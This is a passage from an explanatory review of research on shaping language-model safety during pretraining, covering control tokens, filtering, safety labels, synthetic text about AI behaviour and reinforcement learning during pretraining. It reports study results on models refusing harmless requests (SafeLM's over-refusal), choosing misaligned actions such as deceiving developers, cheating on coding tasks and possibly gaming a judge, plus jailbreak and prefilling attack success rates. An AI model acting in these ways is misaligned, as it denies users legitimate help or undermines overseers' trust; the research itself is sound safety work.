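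After ten rounds, the conditional model's responses scored up to ten times lower on average than the ordinary model's, for both toxicity and personal information. The most effective toxicity prompts against each model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditional model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust objective on toxicity and the least robust on personal information.

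In the personal-information task, conditional training made most prompts less effective, but a persistent attacker could still find some that worked at least as well as before. The averages do not show this. The strongest prompts listed for the conditional model drew 0.058 items per character, or one every 17 characters, compared with 0.036 for the strongest listed for the ordinary model. Scores were still rising after the tenth round for every objective, so ten rounds were not enough to find the limit for any of these models.

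### Diversity

Korbak and colleagues measured variety in two ways. They used the entropy of the words across 2,048 samples to check whether a model uses a wide vocabulary, and the share of distinct words within a sample to check whether it repeats itself.

Conditional training lowered entropy somewhat and filtering lowered it less, while both produced about as little repetition as ordinary pretraining. The weighting methods and unlikelihood training kept entropy normal but slightly increased repetition. None of the changes was large, and no model collapsed.

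Some loss of entropy was to be expected, because the threshold counted only about the safest 5% of sentences as good. A model that kept strictly to that 5% would have a KL divergence from the corpus of −log 0.05, or 3 nats, for the first sentence alone. If the threshold rejected only the worst 5%, the divergence would be 0.05 nats. The loss of variety therefore results from the choice of target rather than a failure of training, and a developer can reduce it by relaxing the threshold.

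The models clearly did not keep strictly to the safest 5%, or they would have given most of GPT-3's sentences almost no probability. A small network can hardly predict whether a harmless sentence will score 0.0005 or 0.0007. The "good" token probably pushed the models towards blander text in general, with no sharp boundary.

### A recipe for control tokens

A developer who wants to use conditional training can follow the same steps:

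1. Split each document into sentences, or code into lines, and score every piece.
2. Choose a threshold by training small models at several values and comparing both misalignment and general ability. For personal information and Python style, the best threshold was simply zero, so any detected fault made a piece bad.
3. Add two new tokens to the vocabulary and put one of them in front of each piece.
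4. Leave a random 1% of the pieces unmarked.
5. To generate text, start with the "good" token and set the probability of both control tokens to zero from then on. For code, block only "bad", let the model write "good" before each new line, and delete those tokens afterwards.

The first step, scoring the corpus, adds proportionally more compute when the classifier is large relative to the language model. Cui and colleagues use the standard estimate that a network with N parameters needs about 6N operations per token in training and 2N per token in inference. Detoxify has about as many parameters as the 2023 models, so scoring the corpus must have added about a third to the compute for one training run. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, the same classifier would add about half a percent. A developer can also reuse the scores in later runs.

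Leaving 1% of sentences without a control token brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3 and made hardly any difference to misalignment. It may also help during generation, when the program blocks both control tokens and the model has to begin its second sentence without one. The unmarked sentences are its only training examples of doing so. The samples were at most 128 tokens long, so the experiment did not test whether the effect of a single "good" token lasts through a long document. Inserting the token before every sentence would be a cautious alternative.

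One percent may be too little if people will use the model without any token. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address of the source in front of each document. A model trained only on documents with addresses did much worse when tested without them. On one set of science questions, its accuracy fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. They solved the problem by training on documents without addresses for the last tenth of the run.

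Developers also have to decide whether the model should learn to predict the marks. Gao and colleagues left the addresses out of the training loss because including them slightly lowered performance in early trials. Conditional training includes its control tokens in the loss, which can be useful because the probability the model assigns to a "bad" token is an estimate of how likely the upcoming text is to be bad.

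The "bad" token remains a risk. The researchers said the model tends to write toxic text after it, though not always, since about 95% of sentences carried that label. One suggestion was to delete the token from the vocabulary and the parameters before releasing the model, but anyone who has the parameters could still try to recover it.

To add the tokens to an already trained model, Korbak and colleagues gave each new token the average of the existing tokens' internal representations, plus a little noise. The model still got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of further training.

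### What the scores leave untested

The same classifier, Detoxify, labelled the training text and graded the results, so any fault it cannot detect was missed in both. A veiled insult might score only 0.02. The strict threshold would still count it as bad during training, but if the finished model wrote it, the test would record it as almost harmless. Detoxify probably also flags harmless text. In Welbl and colleagues' study, human raters usually found nothing toxic in the texts that an automatic score still flagged after strong detoxification. Because no human raters checked the results, the thirteenfold improvement is measured only by Detoxify's score, and readers might notice a smaller or larger change.

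The phrase "human preferences" in the title also overstates the role of human judgment in the experiment. Detoxify was trained on human ratings of comments, but the style checker applies fixed rules, and Scrubadub combines fixed patterns with a program that finds names. Nobody compared two texts and chose the one they preferred. The results therefore show that pretraining can steer a model by an automatic score, but a developer still has to find a score worth using.

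The paper opens by listing falsehoods among the faults that models pick up from the internet, but none of its three tasks concerns truth. Truth is hard to score, and control tokens add another difficulty, because a model can learn from them only if it recognises what the "good" sentences have in common. Polite sentences share a tone, but true sentences about unrelated subjects may share nothing that a small network can detect.

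The tests also don't measure social bias, which conditional training could make worse. Classifiers overrate the toxicity of some harmless sentences about minorities, and with a threshold of 0.00056, very few of these sentences are likely to count as good. A model asked for "good" text may therefore rarely mention these groups. A simple check would be to compare how often they appear in its samples and in those of an ordinary model.

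### Control tokens in larger models

When a reader asked whether the results would change for models with billions of parameters, the researchers said they were not sure. They considered the steady fall in misalignment with more data weak evidence that larger models would benefit too. They did not expect their method to produce a finished assistant as efficiently as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they thought it could reduce the amount of such training needed.

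Google's PaLM 2, a far larger language model from the same year, is an early example of control tokens being used outside a small experiment. Korbak and colleagues note that its developers added the tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data and had good results on toxicity. Marking only part of the data is attractive because less text has to be scored and the model still sees plenty of ordinary text.

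Cui and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, have since found something similar for quality labels. They had a language model grade documents on criteria such as expertise and density of facts, then put a label from "low" to "high" in front of each one. Labelling only the mathematics and code, 15% of the data, raised a 7.5-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 46.8 to 53.1, and labelling everything raised it to 53.2. The gain almost disappeared when they left out the label at generation, which suggests that it came from asking for high quality and not from a side effect of training. These experiments show that conditional training works in models about 60 times the size of those from 2023, but the researchers aimed to improve mathematics and code and did not measure toxicity.

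Gao and colleagues measured toxicity with Detoxify, using the same sampling procedure as the 2023 comparison. Their model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens. When its texts started with Wikipedia's address, they were several times less toxic than those of an ordinary model without an address. The model had learned what kind of writing goes with which site, so the address of a civil source could serve as the "good" token without a classifier having labelled the corpus.

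*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the original experiment. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and marked only harmful passages, inserting a warning token at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. At each step of generation, they consider several continuations and discard the half after which the warning token is most likely. They thus use the control token as a built-in classifier, rather than as an instruction to the model as in 2023.

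The main measure was how often a model complied with harmful requests after further training on harmless mathematics. With ordinary pretraining, the rate was 38.8%. Rewriting harmful documents and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons reduced it to 20.0%, and using the warning tokens with the new way of generating text reduced it to about 8%.

Filtering did well in the 2023 comparison but failed this test. A model trained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8% of the requests, more than the ordinary model. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A filtered model has few insults to imitate when it writes unprompted, but nothing in its training data prepares it to refuse a request.

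A model may also comply with few harmful requests because it refuses too many requests in general. Maini and colleagues found no excessive refusal in their tests. However, Minder and colleagues report that the finished model, SafeLM, refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own models. When they instead applied their own fine-tuning to SafeLM's base model, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from its fine-tuning and from a general tendency to refuse.

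These later studies support the idea of marking text, in models with 13 to 60 times as many parameters as the original. They provide much less evidence about the ranking of the five objectives, because they changed the marks, the data and the measures all at once. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, still describe the 2023 finding on toxicity as a result at the scale of 100 million parameters. Small experiments can also underestimate a method's benefit. Minder and colleagues compared adding their first-person comments throughout pretraining with adding them only near the end. On a test of moral dilemmas, starting early gave an advantage of about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion that had also seen five times as much text.

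## Whether to intervene in pretraining, in fine-tuning or in both

In the 2023 comparison, models produced much less unwanted text after conditional training than after ordinary pretraining. But most developers already reduce such text after pretraining, so the more useful comparison is with a model that receives feedback only at that later stage. Korbak and colleagues made that comparison too, and several groups have since tested interventions at different stages of training in larger models.

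### The 2023 fine-tuning test

Korbak and colleagues took two saved copies of the model from each ordinary pretraining run, one from halfway through the 3.3 billion tokens and one from nine-tenths of the way. They trained the first copy for another 1.66 billion tokens and the second for another 300 million, using each of the five feedback objectives. They compared the results with those of conditional training from the first token. The average penalties in the personal-information task were as follows:

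| When the model received feedback | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Throughout | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% of tokens | 0.0018 |
| Last 10% of tokens | 0.0023 |

The paper gives the shortest run as 3.3 billion tokens at this point, apparently a slip for about 330 million. Korbak and colleagues describe feedback throughout training as two to three times as effective as feedback in the last tenth, but these figures give a ratio of about 1.8. They also found a clear gap for toxicity, and neither late start matched feedback from the beginning on Python style.

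Adding feedback only during fine-tuning also gave less protection against adversarial prompts. In the personal-information task, the model trained with feedback throughout took ten rounds of simulated attacks to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

The test does not separate the effect of early feedback from the effect of more feedback. The model that received feedback throughout training saw ten times as much labelled text as the one that received it only in the last tenth, and no model received feedback only at the start. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. The shortest run was also at a disadvantage if it used control tokens, because adding them to a trained model made the model worse for the first 100 million tokens, a third of that run.

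The larger limit is that all the reported fine-tuning was supervised. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with KL penalties, but left it out, without giving figures, because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, as Mukobi and colleagues' many failed runs showed, so a poor result in one project is weak evidence about the method. The paper therefore does not show that pretraining with feedback beats reinforcement learning from human feedback, although readers could easily take its abstract that way.

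The test favored fine-tuning in one respect, by giving it 10% or 50% of the training budget. Korbak and colleagues note that other projects of the time spent between 0.1% and 1.6%. However, the fine-tuning data was ordinary web text and code, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually relies on selected examples of good answers.

### Later studies changed different things

Later researchers have mostly asked the broader question of whether any change to pretraining makes a model safer after fine-tuning. Some changed the pretraining text. For example, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to a clean corpus in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Others intervened during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers train the model on a smaller amount of selected text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026 with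 Korbak as first author, is one such study.

| Study | What changed | Largest model | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Objective or tags, with the same source text | 124 million parameters | Toxicity, personal information, code style |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Amount of toxic text | 1 billion | Toxicity |
| Sam and colleagues | Harmful text rewritten, refusals added, optional tags | 1.7 billion | Compliance with harmful requests |
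| Li, Tang and colleagues | Safety labels between passages | 4 billion | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Minder and colleagues | First-person comments on documents | 3 billion | Values, compliance with harmful requests |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Added text about how AI systems behave | 6.9 billion | Choices in scenarios about AI |
| OpenAI | The same kind of text, in midtraining | Similar to o4-mini | Scenarios, chats, agent tasks |

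Only the first two studies measured offensive text directly. The others are indirect evidence about offensiveness, because a model can refuse to help with a burglary and still be rude. They also test different hypotheses, so even if rewriting harmful documents works, tagging them or changing the training objective might not.

### Early feedback with the amount held fixed

Minder and colleagues' design best separates timing from quantity. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The first-person comments appeared throughout pretraining for one model and only in midtraining for the other, but both were trained on exactly the same tokens in total. They then fine-tuned both models in the same way.

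The advantage of early comments over late ones depended on the test. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in training, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 points less often than the model with late comments and 18 points less often than a model with no comments, so late comments didn't help. But late comments worked at least as well as early ones on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals a model learns in fine-tuning, while values take longer to form. They trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

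Sam and colleagues varied the starting point in more detail, using the methods behind SafeLM, the model from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining*. The safety material included refusals, harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger while keeping the facts and, in some versions, the warning token. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced this material from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model saw only safe text.

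With ordinary text generation, starting the intervention 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining usually gave the safest models, both before and after they learned to follow instructions. The model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe before instruction training. After further training on harmless mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. But with SafeBeam, which uses the warning token to discard risky continuations during generation, starting at the beginning worked best. SafeBeam relies on a firm association between the token and harmful text, and longer training gives the model more chances to learn that association.

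Starting early did not clearly reduce ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% with a start at 0% and 36.1% with safe text only. However, models that started later also trained on less rewritten text and fewer refusals, so Sam and colleagues' study does not isolate the effect of timing, whereas Minder and colleagues' does. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone cannot explain the results, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of this material. The differences between neighbouring starting points may still be partly noise, since the error bars seem to cover repeated sampling from each model but not repeated pretraining.

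Together, the two studies give some support to the idea that timing matters, but not to a general rule that earlier is better.

### Why toxic text can make detoxification easier

Li, Chen and colleagues found that models were easier to detoxify after pretraining when the corpus included toxic text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which is already filtered web text. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added posts from the forum 4chan until these made up as much as 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

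In their explanation, a network often represents a concept as a direction in its internal activations, and these directions overlap because the network has more concepts than dimensions. In a toy experiment, they trained a tiny network to store 12 patterns in four dimensions and made some patterns rare. The directions for the rare patterns overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as those patterns became more common. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, pushing the model away from it may therefore also disturb unrelated concepts.

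In the full-sized models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal activations slightly better after training with 4chan. Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Li, Chen and colleagues then tried several remedies on the finished models:

- an instruction to be respectful, placed in the prompt;
- supervised fine-tuning;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and aims at the same target distribution as KL-regularised reinforcement learning, but without rollouts;
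- steering, which shifts the activations away from the toxic direction during generation.

The table shows average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text.

| Remedy | Clean corpus: toxicity | Loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 2.68 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
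| DPO | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was much more toxic than the clean model without a remedy, but less toxic with any of the remedies. The difference was small for supervised fine-tuning and very large for DPO, which hardly changed the clean model.

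The evidence for steering is weaker than it looks, because the same setting harmed the model trained on 4chan more than the clean model. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity from about 14 to 25. At about the same loss, the 4chan model with medium steering had a toxicity of 14.3 and the clean model with strong steering had 13.3, so the extra toxic data brought no benefit on this measure. The same comparison favoured the 4chan model on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, where it scored 8.2 and the clean model scored 19.8.

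Strong steering also reduced the success rate of adversarial attacks, from 80% to 46% for the clean model and from 82% to 38.5% for the other model. With 200 prompts, the gap between 46% and 38.5% could fairly easily be due to chance.

Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose at higher proportions. The 10% figure is unlikely to apply to other corpora, because much of C4's toxic text had already been filtered out, and a less heavily filtered corpus may already contain enough for the model to learn the concept. A developer who will detoxify the model later therefore has less reason to remove every toxic document, though this doesn't imply that developers should add more.

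### Two ways filtering can fail

SafeLM's developers found that their filtered model complied with more harmful requests than an ordinary one, and they attributed this to its lack of knowledge about harm. Li, Chen and colleagues' results fit that explanation.

Li, Tang and colleagues found a different problem. A model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. In their synthetic world of invented drugs and outcomes, stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as a harmless warning, but naming a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure counts as harmful. They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the corpus, taught them all to refuse harmful requests, and then attacked them.

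| Treatment of the corpus | Attack success on the prompt or response | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on legitimate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Rewrite harmful statements | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| Remove everything about harmful outcomes | near 0 | near 0 | 53.9% |
| Remove harmful statements, add safety labels | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

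The filtered model had never read a harmful statement, but it had learned the warnings and could reverse them. The only way to prevent this was to remove the warnings too, but then the model could no longer answer many legitimate questions. Safety labels gave a much better compromise between safety and the ability to answer such questions.

In this world, harmful and harmless facts are mirror images of each other, which makes it unusually easy to infer the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The experiment is more relevant to dangerous information than to offensive language, because a model can produce an insult without combining facts and can avoid insults without losing useful knowledge.

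### Labels in pretraining need matching fine-tuning

Li, Tang and colleagues also compared using safety labels in pretraining only, in fine-tuning only, in both and in neither, which the 2023 paper did not do. Their main models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the labelled text, a document ends after an "Unsafe" label, so the model learns to stop there.

All four models also had ordinary safety fine-tuning. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests under two standard attacks, prefilling and GCG. The researchers ran GCG on two sets of requests.

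| Safety labels | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Labels in fine-tuning account for most of the improvement. Adding labels in pretraining more than halved the remaining success rate of the prefilling attack, but labels in pretraining alone did not help after fine-tuning. The model had learned from them, since they reduced harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9% before any fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on conversations without labels apparently taught the model to stop judging its own text.

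The model with labels in both stages was also better at recognising unsafe responses. It caught 91% of them, compared with 80% for the model with labels only in fine-tuning, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Using both stages was better at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. However, the gap in recognition narrowed quickly as size increased, so adding labels in pretraining might help less in a very large model.

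Minder and colleagues similarly found that the early comments improved choices in the moral dilemmas mainly when the fine-tuning answers were written in the same voice as the comments. With the original answers from public datasets, most of the benefit disappeared.

These results also cast doubt on the practical value of the 2023 findings. Korbak and colleagues measured toxicity right after pretraining and did not turn the conditional model into a chatbot. If a developer fine-tuned it on conversations without control tokens, much of the thirteenfold improvement might be lost. Keeping the "good" token in the fine-tuning data is an easy precaution, though the 2023 experiments did not test it.

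### Text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model learns how an AI assistant behaves partly from what people write about AI. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles, stories and lectures about AI systems that either resist a temptation or give in to it. To test the models, they gave each one a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers.

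| Corpus | Misaligned choices, scenarios used for the synthetic text | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, unlike in the SafeLM experiments, but good examples helped far more. After both models had the same fine-tuning and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, a result similar to Li, Chen and colleagues' finding about toxic text.

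Good examples worked almost as well when they were added late. A model that saw them only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw ten times as many throughout pretraining. Average benchmark scores fell from 49% to 47% with the late examples and to 45% with examples throughout.

OpenAI then tried the late version on a stronger model. The researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same kind of text, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. They left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect. One version of the model got good examples, one got bad examples and one got neither.

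On the original scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. In more realistic chats, the model with good examples and the model with bad examples mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the model with neither. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well.

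This is good evidence that late examples of this type do not generalise far. It is weaker evidence against changing pretraining in general, because OpenAI did not test examples throughout pretraining, and 340 million tokens may be too few. Examples throughout pretraining might still generalise, since Minder and colleagues found that early comments worked on unfamiliar dilemmas while late ones failed. Nobody has yet compared early and late examples at the scale of OpenAI's model.

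### What survives later training

One of the main arguments for intervening in pretraining is that the effects should be harder to remove. Customers often fine-tune models, and doing so even on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Behaviour learned over hundreds of billions of tokens might last longer than behaviour learned from a few hundred thousand conversations.

Minder and colleagues tested this by training their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models got worse, but those with early comments still had the best values. The models also refused less often. Direct harmful requests had succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time after it, and early comments gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, so repeating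 a small amount of fine-tuning data preserved refusals better than changing the whole of pretraining.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested fine-tuning on the assumption that the developer controls the fine-tuning service. They mixed about 30 of the original examples into the data for every model, and for their own model they also changed the prompt format so that each answer began with a safety judgement. After training on openly harmful examples, their model complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with more than 75% for SafeLM, or more than 60% with SafeBeam. Without the two measures, their model's compliance rate rose to 79.5%, and even after harmless fine-tuning it was 20.8%.

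Pretraining still made some difference under the controlled conditions. As training on harmful examples went on, the model that had learned the labels only in fine-tuning soon stopped using them, while the model that had also been trained on them in pretraining kept using them for longer. This supports the claim that pretraining makes a behaviour more durable, but not that it makes a model safe to give to someone who wants to remove its safeguards.

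### Cost, changing norms and over-refusal

Each pretraining run for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. If compute scales with the number of tokens, the extra billion tokens at the end would take about 36 GPU-hours. A developer who finds a fault in the scorer, such as a bias against African American English, can therefore repeat the late stage hundreds of times with the compute needed for one new pretraining run.

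Norms also change, as when a word becomes offensive or a community reclaims it, and a company may want different standards for a children's tutor and a tool for crime novelists. When standards change after pretraining, filtering is the hardest method to undo, because the model never learned from the missing text. Rewriting keeps the facts but loses the original wording. Tagging keeps the original text, so later fine-tuning can apply a different standard, although the model will still associate the old tags with the old standard.

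An intervention in pretraining can also make a model refuse too much. Li, Tang and colleagues found that SafeLM declined harmless requests for a travel plan in Shakespearean style and an advertisement for nappies. It scored 13% on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, compared with 27% for their ordinary model and 28% for their model with safety labels. Minder and colleagues' test with different fine-tuning indicated that much of the excess refusal comes from SafeLM's fine-tuning, so a developer can probably correct it without a new pretraining run.

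The main advantage of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning is that it can penalise faults that appear only in the model's own answers. None of these studies measured this advantage. Some groups now also use reinforcement learning during pretraining.

### Choosing a stage

The best choice depends mostly on what the developer controls and what is likely to change.

- If a base model already exists and writes offensive text only occasionally, fine-tuning is the sensible place to start, with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty for the faults that remain. The ideal model is very close to the base model in this case, and no study has shown that a new pretraining run would do better than well-tuned reinforcement learning.
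- If the developer is about to train a new base model anyway, it makes sense to keep most of the toxic text, label it, and use the same labels in fine-tuning. Li, Tang and colleagues' results support using both stages, and scoring the corpus costs little next to training a large model on it.
- If a full run is too expensive, a short extra stage at the end of pretraining can strengthen refusals. The developer should test it on tasks unlike the added text, since that is where OpenAI found no reliable benefit.
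- If the aim is to give a model broad values that carry over to unfamiliar situations, starting early has the best evidence, though it comes from one study of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The fine-tuning answers have to express the same values.
- If standards change often or differ between customers, only the most stable judgements belong in pretraining. Fine-tuning or written instructions can handle the rest.
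- If customers will fine-tune the model through the developer's own service, the developer should mix some of the original safety examples into every job and test the model again afterwards. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, one safety example for every 20 others was enough.
- If the developer will release the parameters, none of these methods reliably prevents misuse. Where the danger lies in specific knowledge, removing that knowledge and the facts that imply it may work, at a considerable cost in usefulness.
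- If the problem is falsehood, these studies offer little guidance, because none of them set out to make a model's factual statements more accurate. Rewards for correct answers and for admitting uncertainty, applied after pretraining, have much more direct evidence behind them.

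## Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Developers usually begin reinforcement learning only after they have a finished base model. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that begins it during pretraining. The method, Self-Improving Pretraining, came out of Meta in January 2026. While the model learns from web documents, it also writes its own continuations of them, and a stronger, already post-trained model judges those continuations.

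### How the method works

Each training step has four parts:

1. The program splits a stretch of a document into a prefix and a suffix of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words.
2. It gathers candidates for the suffix. These can be the original text, a rewrite by another model, and up to 16 rollouts by the model in training.
3. A judge scores the candidates for quality, often together with safety or factuality.
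4. The model trains on the best candidate, or on the best against the worst.

The quality judge reads the prefix and two candidates and picks the better one. A candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Tan and colleagues first tried Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. It did no better than chance at telling a real suffix from a deliberately corrupted one, because it favoured text that felt complete over text that fitted the context. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy above 90%. They used the fine-tuned model for the safety experiments and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, for quality and factuality.

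The safety judge reads only the candidate, so it can miss a reply such as "Yes, they all deserve it", which is offensive only because of the prefix.

The factuality judge gives 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. It uses the original suffix as a reference and is told to assume that this text is accurate. Without a reference, the judge is unreliable. In a test on 200 human-written suffixes, GPT-OSS-120B found definite hallucinations in 21%, while GPT-4o found them in 2% with the same instructions. But if the original document contains a misconception, such as that a broken mirror brings bad luck, the judge will probably accept the same claim from the model, so the reward is better suited to catching invented facts than common misconceptions.

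The rewriter was trained to change unsafe suffixes and copy safe ones. It received a reward for a safe suffix only if the copy was exact, while its reward for an unsafe one was the average of the rewrite's safety and quality scores. By the end of training, its versions of safe suffixes shared about 98% of their tokens with the originals, compared with 63% for unsafe ones.

### Reward-filtered likelihood and online DPO

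Reward-filtered likelihood is the simpler of the two training objectives. It trains the model by ordinary maximum likelihood on only the highest-scoring candidate, so it does not directly lower the probability of a bad rollout.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the loser as well. It starts from the target distribution of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, π\*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Solving for the reward gives

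r(x) = β log[π\*(x)/π0(x)] + β log Z.

For two continuations of the same prefix, the last term is the same and cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The difference in reward therefore depends only on the two log ratios. DPO puts the trained model π in place of π\* and a reference model πref in place of π0. For a chosen text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, it minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/πref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/πref(y⁻)] ),

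where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into the probability of being preferred, as in an ordinary reward model. At the start, π equals πref and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of y⁺ and halved that of y⁻, the expression in brackets is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, and the loss is 0.63.

Ordinary DPO trains on preference pairs collected in advance, while online DPO makes new pairs from the current model's rollouts during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B. The model's win rate on the AlpacaEval helpfulness test rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with ordinary DPO and to 83.1% with online DPO. GRPO, which also uses fresh rollouts, reached 75.2%.

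DPO's loss does not depend on who wrote the two texts it compares, so one of them can be the original suffix or a rewrite. This helps early in pretraining, when every rollout is gibberish and choosing the best of 16 would teach the model very little about English. An original suffix shows it what a good continuation looks like. In Tan and colleagues' runs, the judge mostly chose originals and rewrites at first, then increasingly chose rollouts as the model improved.

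### Results when training continues from a base model

The main experiments trained a finished 1.4-billion-parameter base model for another 2,000 steps, using online DPO with 16 rollouts per prefix. The table shows the results, with an untreated 8-billion-parameter Llama model for comparison. Quality is the percentage of comparisons won against the 1.4-billion-parameter base model, which therefore scores 50 by definition. The last column is the average score on eight standard multiple-choice or yes/no tests.

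| Reward | Quality | Factuality | Safety | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.0 | 42.3 | 76.9 | 47.6 |
| Quality | 86.3 | 43.6 | 84.9 | 50.8 |
| Quality and factuality | 84.0 | 57.6 | 85.1 | 50.5 |
| Quality and safety | 73.6 | 38.0 | 91.1 | 49.1 |
| None (8B base model) | 66.1 | 26.3 | 71.0 | 63.1 |

Each reward improved the quality it measured, while ordinary training for the same number of steps left safety and factuality almost unchanged. But rewarding only safety lowered the model's factuality score from 42.3 to 38.0, compared with 40.8 after ordinary training on the same text.

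Rewarding quality alone raised safety by 8 points, over half of the 14-point gain in the safety run. This suggests that part of the gain comes from better writing in general, though the comparison is rough because the safety run used a different judge and a less filtered corpus. The safety score averages results from very different tests. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of safe continuations rose from 88.1% to 96.0%. On the unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of harmful questions and harmless look-alikes, it rose from 39.5% to just 49.0%.

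The factuality score is hard to interpret because it averages different kinds of measurement, including win rates against the base model and scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The 8-billion-parameter model did better than the small base model on TruthfulQA and on biographies, but it won only 8–15% of the comparisons in HaluEval, which is also part of the average. Those comparisons probably reflect something besides knowledge.

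GPT-OSS-120B also graded most of the tests, often with the same instructions it had used as judge during training. Some of the gain in quality and factuality may therefore come from the model learning to write what this judge scores highly. Scores rose less on the tests that need no judge. The stricter TruthfulQA score rose from 22.4 to 27.7, and scores on the standard tests rose by about 3 points. These gains are good evidence that the model did improve.

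Tan and colleagues cite the 8-billion-parameter model to argue that their small model is not simply copying a larger one. But the 8-billion-parameter model had no post-training and the judges did, so the small model may still have learned post-trained habits from its judge. A better comparison would apply the same judge and the same amount of compute to the 1.4-billion-parameter model after pretraining, using ordinary chat prompts.

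### A collapse that scored 99.5 for safety

Tan and colleagues also varied the training objective in the safety experiment. The table shows some of these versions, with quality measured separately after ordinary and unsafe prefixes.

| Training | Quality, ordinary | Quality, unsafe | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, rewrites only | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Likelihood, one rollout, no judge | 2.0 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
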